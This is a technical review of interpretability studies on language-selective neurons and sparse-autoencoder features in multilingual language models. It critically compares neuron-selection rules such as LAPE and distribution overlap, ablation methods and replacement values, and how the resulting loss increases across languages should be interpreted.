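The closest study to tracing a German neuron's effect on later layers is *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026). They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 54 prompts in nine languages, each asking for the opposite of a word such as "big" or "hot". They estimated every neuron's contribution to the answer by multiplying its activation by a gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in that activation. The contributions of hundreds of neurons strongly identified the prompt's language. One neuron in the last layer, which an automatic description associates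 with Arabic grammatical forms, had an average estimated contribution of 9.42% on Arabic prompts and 0.01% on the others. But Arora and colleagues found no neuron that controls the output language on its own.

These language neurons were spread throughout the model, with a large peak in the final layers. A feed-forward neuron in the last layer can affect the output only directly, because no layers follow it. Many of the language neurons in the 8B model may therefore work quite differently from L3N669. But prompts with one-word answers favour neurons that help produce that word, so the peak could be smaller on ordinary text. Arora and colleagues can also estimate one neuron's effect on another, with or without the paths through other neurons, and they tested this on subject-verb agreement. The same technique could show whether neurons that store German sequences depend on language neurons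 in earlier layers.

Sparse-autoencoder features also suggest that direct effects on tokens become more language-specific with depth. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) identified 540 language-specific features in Llama 3.2 1B and calculated which tokens each one boosts, much as in the direct logit attribution above. Features in earlier layers tended to boost generic tokens, often English ones, while those in deeper layers increasingly boosted tokens from a particular language.

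Other work traces where language signals come from. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) studied Llama 3.2 1B and small models they had trained on five languages, approximating each model's feed-forward layers with a second network made of sparse features. In the late layers, they found a few features that were active on 50% to 100% of the tokens in one language. Information from early-layer features and from the tokens themselves activated these late features. They caution that models with more than 10 billion parameters may use additional mechanisms. In Gemma 2 9B, *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) traced a Chinese feature at layer 23 mainly to the output of that layer's attention. Both studies support the idea that a language signal builds up over several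 layers, but neither measures how much of the next-token loss depends on later components responding to it.

The change in dependence over training has no close equivalent in larger models either. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) tracked which neurons represent a given concept in each language as the multilingual BLOOM models trained. In the 560-million-parameter model, these neurons overlapped only weakly across languages at first and much more by step 400,000. A larger model's internal arrangement therefore also changes over a long period, though the study measured the overlap between neurons and not the damage from removing them.

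In a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, ablating Chinese-selective neurons raised the loss on an example sentence from Wu and colleagues by an average of 10.7 nats, with increases on essentially every Chinese token. A model that spread its probability evenly over Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens would have a loss of 11.8 nats. If the intact model's loss on the sentence was above 1.1 nats, which is likely, the ablated model did worse than this even spread. The ablated model must have put most of its probability on wrong tokens, because missing knowledge alone would not raise the loss above that of an even spread.

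## Removing groups of neurons or features and measuring the loss in every language

Most experiments on language neurons remove one language's whole set and then measure the loss in several languages. Tang and colleagues introduced the most widely used rule for choosing the neurons, and later studies have changed the rule, the size of the sets or the kind of component they remove. In each study, the loss usually rises far more in the target language than in the others. The main exceptions are English, Chinese and pairs of related languages.

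### Choosing neurons by how often they are active

Tang and colleagues score neurons by language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. They ran each model on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language and counted a neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero. This gives each neuron one activation rate p per language, the share of that language's tokens on which the neuron is active. Dividing each rate by the sum of the rates gives shares q that add up to 1, and LAPE is the entropy of those shares:

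qₖ = pₖ / (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₗ)

LAPE = −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + … + qₗ ln qₗ)

The entropy is 0 if the neuron is active in only one language, and it reaches its maximum if the neuron is equally active in all of them. The maximum is ln 3, or 1.10, for three languages and ln 7, or 1.95, for the seven that Tang and colleagues used. Here are four invented neurons:

| Activation rates in French, German and English | Shares | LAPE |
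|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.94, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.28 |
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.03 | 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | 0.77 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 |
| 0.009, 0.0003, 0.0003 | 0.94, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.28 |

For the first neuron, French adds 0.06 to the entropy and the other two languages add 0.11 each. The last neuron gets the same score even though it is active on fewer than one French token in a hundred, because LAPE depends only on the ratios between the rates. Tang and colleagues therefore also required each of the 1% of neurons with the lowest LAPE to have an activation rate in at least one language above the 95th percentile of all rates in the model.

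A neuron counts towards every language in which it passes that threshold, so the sets can overlap. In the largest LLaMA-2, the rule selected about 23,000 neurons, but the seven sets add up to 34,527, so each selected neuron belongs to 1.5 sets on average. English has only 836 neurons, while each of the other six languages has between 4,980 and 6,154.

### How the rule changes the matrix

Tang and colleagues set each language's neurons to zero and measured the rise in perplexity on a million tokens of Wikipedia text per language. They used articles from after September 2022, so that the models would not have seen them in training. In the smallest LLaMA-2, with 7 billion parameters, they compared LAPE with three other rules, each of which selected 1% of the model's neurons or parameters:

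| Rule | What it selects | Damage matrix |
|---|---|---|
| LAPE | Neurons with a low entropy of activation rates | Large increases mainly on the diagonal |
| Activation rate alone | Neurons active on more than 95% of a language's tokens | No clear language pattern |
| Average activation | Neurons with a low entropy of average activations | Some damage to the wrong language; for example, removing the Indonesian neurons hurts Spanish |
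| Parameter change | Parameters that change little when the model trains further on one or two languages but a lot on the others | No clear language pattern |

The second rule probably fails because it never compares languages. A neuron that is active on 98% of the tokens in every language satisfies it, and removing that neuron is likely to harm the model's performance in all of them. Averages are a better guide, but a few very large activations can raise a neuron's average in a language where it is usually inactive. Tang and colleagues also removed randomly chosen neurons for comparison.

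LAPE gave a similar diagonal pattern in BLOOM, Meta's OPT, Microsoft's Phi-2 and a model from the French company Mistral. The pattern is therefore not unique to LLaMA-2, which matters because about 90% of LLaMA-2's training text was English and at most 0.16% was in each of the other six languages. BLOOM's was much more balanced, with 34% English, 18% Chinese and 14% French.

The matrices are in points of perplexity, so comparisons are safer within a column, where every entry starts from the same perplexity, than along a row. Even if removing the French neurons adds more points to French perplexity than to Indonesian, the French loss may not increase more in nats.

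Removing one language's neurons affects other languages most when they are related to it or share characters with it. Tang and colleagues varied the share of neurons they selected in the largest LLaMA-2 from 0 to 10% and removed the French ones each time. Perplexity rose steeply on French and only a little on most other languages, but it rose more on Spanish. Removing Chinese neurons also affected Japanese, and vice versa, and about 25% of the two languages' neurons were the same. They think this is because the two languages share many characters.

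### What a strong diagonal establishes

A strong diagonal shows that the selected neurons matter to the model's predictions, which was not true of most German-selective neurons in Pythia 70M. It also shows that removing a language's neurons mainly raises the loss in that language.

However, as in the toy case above, both readings predict this result. Neurons that store French phrases and neurons that signal French are both active mainly on French text, so LAPE would select either kind.

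Removing neurons associated with French could also raise the loss on Spanish for different reasons. The languages have many similar words, so a neuron that stores part of a French word may also help with a Spanish one. Or a neuron could signal that a text is in a Romance language, so removing it would hurt both. Measuring the loss on each token could help distinguish these explanations. If the neurons store shared vocabulary, the loss on Spanish should rise mainly on words that resemble French ones, whereas if they signal the language family, it could also rise on words that look nothing like French.

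The selected neurons are concentrated in the early and late layers. In the largest LLaMA-2, which has 80 layers, about 7,000 of them are in the second layer. Layers 5 to 47 have only about 100 each, and the last four have more than 1,000 each. Tang and colleagues suggest that the early neurons help convert text from different languages into a common representation, and that the late ones help turn that representation back into words of a particular language. They found that the model's representations of a sentence and its translation are most alike in the middle layers, where there are few language neurons.

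Removing a whole set takes out early and late neurons together, so the matrix combines effects that can pass through dozens of later layers with effects that are almost direct. In the 7-billion-parameter BLOOM model, LAPE identified no language neurons in the first four of 30 layers and nearly all of them in the last ten. Less of their effect can therefore come from activating later neurons, which is how the German neuron in Pythia 70M worked. Their position doesn't prove that they store words, because a late neuron might just make all common French tokens more likely.

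### Larger sets and a comparison with academic subjects

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, removed larger sets and caused much more damage. They studied three models trained to follow instructions, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and four kinds of text: English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. They selected neurons by how strongly they are active instead of how often. If M is a neuron's average activation on one kind of text, ignoring the sign, its share for Chinese is

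share(Chinese) = M(Chinese) / [M(English) + M(code) + M(Spanish) + M(Chinese)]

A neuron that is equally active on all four has a share of 0.25 for each. One with averages of 0.1 on three kinds of text and 0.9 on Chinese has a Chinese share of 0.75. Armstrong and colleagues first excluded the 0.1% of neurons with the highest average activation overall, because removing those harms every kind of text. They then zeroed the 2% of neurons with the highest share for one kind of text, and subtracted the damage from zeroing an equal number of random neurons:

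| Model | Neurons in each set | Average damage to the target (nats) | Average damage to the rest (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5,017 | 1.82 | −0.012 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4,587 | 2.19 | −0.060 |
| Mistral-7B | 9,175 | 3.37 | +0.006 |

The negative values mean that removing the selected neurons hurt the model slightly less on the other kinds of text than removing random ones did. This is plausible because the selection avoids neurons that are highly active on those texts and a random draw doesn't. Armstrong and colleagues also report ratios of target damage to other damage as high as 595 to 1. The separate averages are more informative than these ratios, which are very sensitive to noise because the denominator is so close to zero.

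The largest increase was 8.58 nats, on Chinese in Mistral-7B, which multiplies the perplexity by about 5,300. The same ablation raised the loss on English by only 0.013 nats. Armstrong and colleagues contrast their results with the much smaller perplexity changes that Tang and colleagues report, but the two groups removed sets of different sizes. Tang and colleagues' French set in the largest LLaMA-2 is about 0.27% of the model's neurons, roughly a seventh of the share that Armstrong and colleagues removed.

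Most of the neurons they removed were also only moderately selective. The four sets together contain about 8% of the model's neurons, but only 0.65% to 1.14% of the neurons in each model had a share above 0.60 for any one kind of text. Armstrong and colleagues present the small overlap between the sets as evidence that each kind of text has its own neurons. However, the selection rule already makes a large overlap unlikely, because a neuron's four shares add up to 1 and a high share for Chinese leaves little for Spanish.

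The choice of texts also makes a clean matrix easier to get. The four are very different, and no two are as closely related as French and Spanish. Japanese is not among them, so neurons that respond to both Chinese and Japanese would count as purely Chinese. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that LAPE likewise depends on which languages researchers compare. A strong diagonal shows only that the damage is specific to a language compared with the others in the matrix.

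#### How concentrated the damage is

Armstrong and colleagues repeated the ablation with sets ranging from 0.5% to 20% of the neurons. In the introduction, they report that the top 2% accounts for about 94% of the maximum damage across all four kinds of text and all three models, but in the results they give an average of 72%. For Chinese in Mistral-7B, the damage at 2% was 91.6% of the damage at 20%. Since Chinese and Spanish damage levelled off soonest in every model and English damage rose most slowly, 94% is unlikely to be the average, and 72% is the safer figure.

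If each neuron stored its own piece of Chinese, we would expect the damage to keep growing as more neurons are removed, whereas if the neurons carry a signal, the damage should level off once that signal is gone. In Mistral-7B, removing 0.5% of the neurons raised the loss on Chinese by 6.09 nats, removing 2% raised it by 8.58, and the increase at 20% works out to about 9.4.

The early levelling-off fits detection slightly better, but a simpler explanation is that the model's predictions were already no better than chance, so removing more knowledge of Chinese would hardly raise the loss. Mistral-7B has a vocabulary of about 33,000 tokens, and spreading probability evenly over them would give a loss of 10.4 nats. After a rise of 8.58 nats, the loss had probably already reached that level. The curves for smaller increases would be more useful for comparing the two readings.

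Armstrong and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on their language neurons, because the average damage grew with model size, from 1.82 to 3.37 nats. But the three models come from different developers, who trained them on different text with different vocabularies. Any of these differences could also explain the increase. Models of different sizes trained on the same data, like the Pythia models in the French experiment, would provide a better test.

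They also found that the Spanish and Chinese neurons are concentrated in the last layers, with no early group like the one Tang and colleagues saw in LLaMA-2. They suggest that training to follow instructions moved the early language processing into neurons that all languages share. That can't be the whole explanation, because BLOOM's language-specific neurons are similarly concentrated in late layers without such training.

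#### Subjects that a probe can identify

For comparison, Armstrong and colleagues applied the same method to four groups of academic subjects: quantitative subjects, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. None of the 939,008 neurons in the three models had a share above 0.60 for any subject group. Removing a subject's neurons did at most 2.4 times as much damage to that subject as to the others. Yet a probe could identify the subject of a question from the model's activations more than 85% of the time.

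This result shows that the procedure doesn't produce a strong diagonal for every way of dividing up text. A strong diagonal requires neurons whose activity differs greatly between the categories, and languages have many of these while these subjects seem to have none. The result also shows that a model can represent a category clearly without neurons dedicated to it. The information may lie in the combined activity of many neurons, each of which differs only a little between subjects.

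However, the language and subject results aren't directly comparable, because Armstrong and colleagues measured loss on running text for languages and accuracy on multiple-choice questions for subjects. Accuracy changes only when the model's top-ranked answer changes, so it can stay the same even when the model's confidence drops. A ratio of 2.4 also means the harm was not completely even, although removing the elementary-science neurons harmed all four groups.

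Armstrong and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. Chinese and English text consist largely of different tokens, so training on Chinese mostly adjusts neurons that English doesn't use, while questions about biology and physics share most of their vocabulary. This explanation is reasonable, but they tested it only by comparing two kinds of category, without changing any model's training data. It also fits both readings of these neurons, because whether they store the continuations of Chinese tokens or signal that such tokens are present, they would form more easily where the tokens are distinctive.

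### Neurons that activation rates miss

LAPE records only whether an activation is above zero, so it misses two kinds of language-selective neuron. The first kind is active on every language but more strongly on some. For example, a neuron whose activation was always between 2 and 3 on French and between 0.1 and 1 on the other six languages would have the highest possible LAPE, 1.95, even though a single activation would be enough to recognise French. The second kind differs between languages while staying below zero. This is possible in many recent models because their activation function, SiLU, turns negative sums into small negative values, down to about −0.28, instead of setting them to zero.

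*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* proposes comparing the full range of activations. For each neuron and each pair of languages, the method measures how much the two distributions of activations overlap:

overlap(k, k′) = ∫ min(pₖ(v), pₖ′(v)) dv

Here pₖ(v) is the probability density of activation v on language k. The overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no values in common. For example, suppose 10% of a neuron's activations on French are low, 20% are medium and 70% are high, while on English the figures are 70%, 20% and 10%. The overlap is the sum of the smaller figures in each range, which is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4.

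The method then tries all 63 ways of splitting the seven languages into two groups. It picks the split with the lowest overlap between the groups, measured by the most similar pair of languages with one from each group. If that overlap is among the lowest 1% in the model, which meant 0.40 or less in Llama-3.1-8B, the neuron counts as specific to the languages in the smaller group. A neuron can therefore be specific to French alone or to a group such as Chinese and Japanese.

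The table shows what happened in Llama-3.1-8B when the researchers replaced each set's activations with their average on the other languages and measured the loss on Wikipedia text in the target language:

| Target language | Neurons chosen by LAPE | Rise in loss (nats) | Neurons chosen by overlap | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61 | 0.004 | 188 | 1.466 |
| Chinese | 715 | 0.332 | 27 | 0.009 |
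| French | 822 | 0.141 | 780 | 1.208 |
| Spanish | 619 | 0.075 | 616 | 1.843 |
| Vietnamese | 442 | 0.918 | 199 | 1.662 |
| Indonesian | 1,057 | 0.336 | 915 | 0.605 |
| Japanese | 871 | 2.169 | 247 | 1.596 |

Averaged over the languages, the loss increase per neuron was 4.9 times as large with the new method as with LAPE. The ratio fell to about 2.4 when the neurons were set to zero, so part of the advantage comes from how the neurons are removed. Removing the new sets raised the loss in the other languages by only 0.006 nats on average. Moving random neurons by the same number of standard deviations raised the loss by 0.013 nats, both in the target language and in the others.

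The two Spanish sets are almost the same size, but ablating LAPE's 619 neurons raised the loss by 0.075 nats (an 8% increase in perplexity), while ablating the other set's 616 raised it by 1.843 nats (more than a sixfold increase). French shows a similar contrast. A researcher who used only LAPE would have concluded that this model depends very little on its Spanish neurons. The small increase with LAPE's set therefore reflects the choice of neurons and their replacement value at least as much as how the model handles Spanish.

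It also weakens the claim by Tang and colleagues that proficiency in a language depends mainly on the small subset of neurons that LAPE finds. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing that subset made predictions in French and Spanish only slightly worse. The claim fits Japanese much better, where removing the neurons LAPE found raised the loss by more than 2 nats.

#### Chinese neurons shared with Japanese

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports that its new method selected only 27 neurons for Chinese alone, and that removing them had almost no effect. It also reports a set of 232 neurons for Chinese and Japanese together. Removing this set raised the loss by 1.24 nats on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. Of the neurons the method linked to Chinese, 93% were also linked to at least one other language, compared with 20% for French and 8% for Indonesian.

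The diagonal entry for Chinese is therefore weak because of how the method labels neurons. If the comparison had left out Japanese, the method would probably have labeled many of the 232 neurons as Chinese, and the Chinese entry would have been large. This may have happened in Armstrong and colleagues' experiment, where the Chinese row looked extremely clean but nobody measured the loss on Japanese.

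The pattern in Llama-3.1-8B also appears in Aya-23-8B, a model built to work in many languages. Removing Aya's Chinese-only neurons raised the loss on Chinese by 0.25 nats, and also removing the neurons that Chinese shares with other languages brought the increase to 2.36 nats. Most of the extra damage outside Chinese was to Japanese.

Other groups mattered much less in Llama-3.1-8B. The method found 129 neurons for French and Spanish together and 26 for Indonesian and Vietnamese, and removing either set did little harm. Each of these languages mostly depended on its own neurons. French and Spanish seem more separate here than in LLaMA-2, where removing the French neurons clearly hurt Spanish, but the two experiments used different models and selection rules.

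Neurons shared by Chinese and Japanese might store continuations of characters that occur in both languages, or they might signal that the text contains such characters. If they only distinguished these two languages from other languages, the model would still need other information to tell Chinese from Japanese.

### Removing features instead of neurons

The subject experiment showed that a model can represent a category without dedicated neurons, and the same may be true of part of a language signal. Sparse-autoencoder features offer a way to find such signals, since many neurons can contribute to one feature. Deng and colleagues ranked features by a simple difference:

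score = average activation on the target language − average activation on the other languages

They calculated each feature's score from 100 sentences in each of ten languages, using translations of the same sentences so that differences in content would not affect the ranking. In most languages, the top feature scored much higher than any other, and in some the second also scored high. They then removed the top two features for each language, one layer at a time, in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The loss rose much more on the target language than on the others, by an amount that varied a lot between layers.

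Removing two directions gives the same diagonal pattern as removing hundreds or thousands of neurons. Two directions at one layer, like a single neuron, can hardly store a language's vocabulary and grammar, so the result favours the interpretation that these features detect the language. It is weaker evidence about the large neuron sets, because some of those neurons may write to these directions while others do something else.

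Removing French features harmed the model's Spanish partly because some features ranked highly for both languages. In six layers, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features, so removing the French features there removed a Spanish one too. This overlap is possible because the score compares one language with the average of the others, and a feature that is highly active on both French and Spanish still scores well for each.

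#### Why the joint damage can exceed the sum

Deng and colleagues call the two French features synergistic because removing both together does extra damage to French, as described earlier. They conclude that every target language has features that work together in this way.

Redundancy is one possible cause, but the loss isn't linear in the odds, and that can have the same effect. Suppose that the model gives the right French token odds of 99 to 1 and that each of two features independently multiplies the odds by 10:

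| Removed | Odds of the right token | Probability | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| One feature | 9.9 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Both features | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The two separate increases add up to 0.17 nats, a quarter of the joint increase, even though neither feature can compensate at all for the other's removal. When the model is confident about a token, removing some of the support for it raises the loss only a little, and removing more raises it much more. This effect is weaker when the changes are small. Removing the French features raised the loss much less on Spanish and Japanese, which could be why the separate increases there added up to the joint one.

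Removing two groups of neurons together also raised the loss by more than the sum of the increases from removing each group alone. In Llama-3.1-8B, LAPE also selects 989 of the 2,972 single-language neurons that the distribution-aware method finds. Removing only those 989 raised the loss in the target language by 0.27 nats on average, and removing only the other 1,983 raised it by 0.30. Removing all 2,972 raised it by 1.20, about twice the sum. In Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B, removing the two groups separately raised the loss by 0.33 and 0.71 nats, and removing both raised it by 1.40.

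We can't tell from either experiment how much of the excess comes from redundancy. Measuring the drop in the log-odds of the right token would help, since in the example above, removing either feature lowers the log-odds by ln 10 whether or not the other is present. If the joint drop in log-odds still exceeded the sum of the separate drops, the shape of the loss could not explain the excess, and there would be stronger evidence that the features or neurons are redundant.

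#### Finding features with random tokens

Wong and colleagues repeated the test with a different way of choosing features. They took 100 sentences in one language and, for each sentence, made a random sequence of tokens of the same length. A feature qualified if it was active on every real sentence but not on every random sequence. This removed almost all the candidates, because many features respond to punctuation, spacing and other things that occur in any text.

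The experiments covered English, Portuguese, German, Polish and Chinese. Removing features in later layers generally caused more of the selective damage described earlier. One possible explanation is that the features affect the choice of words near the output. Another is that they carry a signal about which language the text is in, which the model can recover from the surrounding tokens in the many layers that remain after an early ablation. Removing the features at several layers at once would show how much of the difference comes from this recovery.

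### Why removing English features or neurons often has little effect

Wong and colleagues suspect that removing English features barely changed the loss because of entanglement with general concepts, but their selection method may also be part of the reason. They average a feature's activation over a whole sequence, so a feature counts as active on a sequence even if it is active on only one token. Random sequences are likely to contain pieces of English words, because such pieces are common in Llama's vocabulary. A feature that responds to English words could therefore be active on every random sequence, and the filter would then discard it.

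The features that did pass support this explanation. Each of the other four languages had a top feature that was strongly active on text in that language, but the top English feature's average activation was close to zero even on English text. Removing that feature would probably do little, however the model processes English. Deng and colleagues left English out of their ablations because it often behaves differently from other languages, so their results can't settle the question.

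English is also an exception in studies of neurons. LAPE finds far fewer neurons for English than for other languages, and Tang and colleagues suggest that a model trained mainly on English needs fewer dedicated neurons for it. In the experiments by Armstrong and colleagues, damage to English rose most slowly as the removed sets grew, which they take as a sign that the model's English ability is spread throughout the network. The weak English results of Wu and colleagues fit the same pattern.

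Given these results, the 1.47 nats that the distribution-aware method achieved with just 188 English neurons looks surprising. The activations help explain it, because most of these neurons are closer to "not English" neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, they have an average activation of about 0.05 on English and 0.69 on the other languages, and 70% of them have a negative average on English.

Replacing these neurons' activations with their average on other languages makes the neurons active on English text, where they are normally almost inactive. This removes very little that the model uses to predict English, since setting the neurons to zero raises the loss on English by only 0.011 nats. But it adds the output that the neurons normally produce on French or Japanese. The large increase in loss from the replacement is therefore poor evidence that these neurons store English. The added output might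 give later layers a false signal that the text is in another language, or it might directly make foreign tokens more likely. In both cases the model's knowledge of English could be intact.

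## How the way of removing a neuron changes the measured damage

Ablating the same neurons can do almost no damage or a great deal, depending on the value that replaces their activations, as with the English neurons of Llama-3.1-8B. The measured damage also depends on the baseline researchers subtract and on how later layers respond to the change.

### Three sources of damage

Li and Janson give three reasons why replacing a component's value can make predictions worse. The first is deletion, where the replacement lacks information about the text that the original value carried. The second is false information, where the replacement normally occurs with a different text, so later layers process the current text as if it were that one. The third is conflict between the replacement and the model's other activations, which can produce a combination that never occurred in training and that later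 layers have not learned to handle.

Setting a French neuron to zero on French text can have three effects at the same time: it deletes whatever the neuron carried, gives later layers the value the neuron normally has on other languages, and conflicts with the signal from any French neurons that are still active.

To isolate the effect of deleting information, Li and Janson replace a component's output with the constant a* that gives the ablated model the lowest average loss on the chosen text. Every constant deletes the same information, because a constant can't depend on the input, so any extra damage from using zero instead of a* must come from false or conflicting information. They tested this on GPT-2 small, using sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people receives something. For the median component, a* did 11% as much damage as zero and 33% as much as the component's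 average output. The components were attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, so the percentages could be quite different for single neurons.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared four kinds of replacement: zero, the neuron's average, its most common value ("peak ablation") and its values on unrelated input ("resampling"). They expected each neuron to have a default activation, usually near zero, and expected values further from that default to take the model further outside its normal range. The table gives the loss of Mistral 7B on a large general text collection after they replaced a random 50% or 90% of its attention neurons:

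| Replacement | Loss with 50% replaced (nats) | Loss with 90% replaced (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.89 | 1.89 |
| Most common value | 2.35 | 6.45 |
| Average | 2.43 | 6.87 |
| Zero | 2.49 | 6.75 |
| Values from random characters | 4.52 | 12.71 |
| Values from random tokens | 4.71 | 7.25 |
| Values from generated text | 5.88 | 10.80 |

All six replacements remove the information the neurons carried about the actual text, yet at 50% the increase in loss ranges from 0.46 to 3.99 nats. Pochinkov and colleagues attribute such differences to noise that takes the model out of its normal range. However, values copied from another input also carry false information about the text, so the experiment doesn't separate the damage caused by false information from the damage caused by taking the model out of its normal range.

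Replacing a neuron's activation with zero, its average or its most common value gives similar results because most attention neurons have activations spread evenly around zero, so the three values are nearly the same. Language-selective neurons are different because researchers choose them for having activations on one language that are far from those on the others.

### Why neither zero nor an average is neutral

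The French neurons in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* have an average activation of 1.13 on French and −0.03 on the other six languages, so setting them to zero puts them very close to their normal value on text that isn't French. Their average over all seven languages is (1.13 − 6 × 0.03)/7, or 0.14, which is still far closer to the non-French value. Quirke and colleagues set their German neuron to its average on English text alone. Each of these choices can give later layers false information about the language.

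The same study tested its neurons in Llama-3.1-8B with both zero and the average on the other languages:

| Target language | Rise in loss with zero (nats) | Rise with the average on other languages (nats) | Neurons with a negative average on the target language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.011 | 1.466 | 70% |
| Spanish | 0.165 | 1.843 | 2% |
| French | 0.297 | 1.208 | 1% |
| Japanese | 0.834 | 1.596 | 2% |
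| Vietnamese | 0.881 | 1.662 | 2% |
| Indonesian | 0.419 | 0.605 | 0% |

In Spanish, replacing the neurons' values with the average did 11 times as much damage as replacing them with zero, and in French it did four times as much. These results don't support the researchers' description of the two replacements as having similar effects in every language except English.

The Spanish result is puzzling because the Spanish neurons' average on other languages is practically zero (−0.01). That overall average may hide a few unusual neurons. About a dozen of the 616 have a negative average on Spanish. If these are strongly active on other languages, as most of the English neurons are, then zeroing them on Spanish text changes very little, but replacing them with their average on other languages makes them strongly active. Indonesian fits this explanation, since it has almost no such neurons and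 its two results are the closest together. But in SmolLM3-3B, 6% of the Vietnamese neurons have a negative average on Vietnamese, and the two replacements still did similar damage (2.45 and 2.67 nats). Replacing only the dozen unusual Spanish neurons would test the explanation. If it is right, most of the 1.84 nats comes from adding signals of other languages to Spanish text, and is a poor measure of what the other 600 neurons contribute.

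### Holding a neuron at its average for its own language

A more informative replacement is the neuron's average activation on its target language. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean ablation deletes only the information that varies across the reference text and keeps what is constant. If the reference text is all French, the language is constant, so holding a French neuron at its French average keeps the signal that the text is French and deletes any information about particular words.

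The toy case from the first section shows the difference. Neuron D is active on all German text, and S stores the continuation of "fast". Suppose that "fast" makes up one German token in a hundred, so that S has an average of 0.01 on German, and that S multiplies the odds of "alle" by 19 to the power of its activation:

| Neuron | Rise in German loss after "fast" with zero (nats) | Rise with the German average (nats) |
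|---|---|---|
| D (switches S on) | 2.3 | 0 |
| S (stores the continuation) | 2.3 | 2.27 |

Holding D at its German average changes nothing on German text, because D already has that value. On English text, it switches S on after the word "fast". If a neuron's value depends only on the language, this replacement should therefore do little damage on the target language and harm performance on other languages instead.

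If a neuron has the same activation throughout German text, it carries no information that distinguishes one German passage from another. In Li and Janson's terms, removing it on German text alone therefore deletes no information. The best constant to replace it with is its German average, and all the damage from zeroing it comes from giving the model false or conflicting information.

Real neurons would give less tidy results. A language signal might be weak at the start of a text and grow as evidence accumulates, so holding it at its average would change the first few predictions, possibly for the better. A neuron that constantly makes common German words more likely would also look like a pure signal in this test, even though it encodes a little knowledge about German. Many recent models also multiply each activation by a second number before the layer uses it, as described in the first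 section. In these models, holding only the activation constant still lets the neuron's output vary from word to word, so researchers would need to hold the product constant.

The main results don't include this comparison. Tang and colleagues and Armstrong and colleagues set neurons to zero, and the distribution-aware study replaced their activations with averages from other languages. Adding the target-language average would require only one more run per language. If the damage almost disappeared, that would be strong evidence that these neurons matter mainly because they provide a steady signal. If most of the damage remained, the variation in their activations from token to token would be important, as we would expect from neurons that store many different continuations.

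### Comparing the damage to Chinese with a uniform guess

Armstrong and colleagues zeroed 2% of the neurons to produce their damage matrices. The largest entry was 8.58 nats, on Chinese in Mistral-7B. Damage that large probably brought the model close to a uniform guess, which gives every token the same probability. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3* lists a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, so a uniform guess has a loss of ln 32,768, or 10.40 nats. As with the Chinese example sentence in Llama 3.1 8B, a loss above that would mean that the model was putting its probability on the wrong tokens.

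The 8.58 nats is the difference between the loss with the Chinese neurons ablated and the loss with random neurons ablated. The total loss is therefore above the 10.40 nats of a uniform guess if the loss on Chinese with random neurons ablated is more than 1.82 nats, a figure Armstrong and colleagues don't report. The intact Mistral 7B had a loss of 1.89 nats in Pochinkov and colleagues' experiment, which is just high enough, but they used different text and possibly a different version of the model. Chinese could also have a lower loss per token if the model splits its characters into several tokens, some of which are easy to predict. The total is probably close to the loss of a uniform guess, but we can't be sure it is higher.

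When Armstrong and colleagues ablated 5% of the neurons instead of 2%, the increase in loss reached 9.03 nats. The threshold drops to 1.37 nats, and the random ablation is also larger, so the model probably did worse than a uniform guess.

We can learn more by splitting the loss at each position into two parts:

loss = −ln P(Chinese) − ln P(true token, given Chinese)

Here P(Chinese) is the total probability on tokens that occur in Chinese text. The first part measures how much probability the model gives to such tokens at all, and the second measures how well it chooses among them. Suppose that the intact model gives Chinese tokens a total probability of 0.98 and the true token gets a fifth of it. The loss is 0.02 + 1.61 = 1.63 nats. Two kinds of damage could follow:

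| After ablation | First part | Second part | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese tokens get only 0.0002 in total, but their relative probabilities don't change | 8.52 | 1.61 | 10.13 |
| Chinese tokens keep 0.98, spread evenly over 2,000 of them | 0.02 | 7.60 | 7.62 |

In the second case, the model has lost everything that helps it choose between Chinese tokens, but the loss has risen by only 6 nats. To raise the loss by 8.58 nats from 1.6 in the same way, the model would have to spread its probability evenly over more than 26,000 tokens, about 80% of the vocabulary. Chinese text probably doesn't use that many of Mistral's tokens. The ablated model must therefore have moved a lot of probability to other languages' tokens or concentrated it on the wrong Chinese ones.

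This is evidence that the damage isn't only missing vocabulary and grammar. A lost language signal would explain it, because the model would predict tokens from another language. But many of the Chinese neurons are in the last layers, where they might directly make all Chinese tokens more likely without passing information about the language to other neurons. Measuring the two parts of the loss separately would show whether the model shifted probability away from Chinese tokens, but not which mechanism was responsible.

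Removing a lot of information doesn't necessarily raise a model's loss to this level. Replacing 90% of Mistral's attention neurons with constants left the loss below 7 nats, and only two of the resampling methods pushed it above 10.4 nats.

### Random baselines and the number of neurons

Armstrong and colleagues subtract a baseline measured on only one random set of neurons per experiment. An unusually harmful or harmless set would therefore shift every entry in a column of the damage matrix by the same amount.

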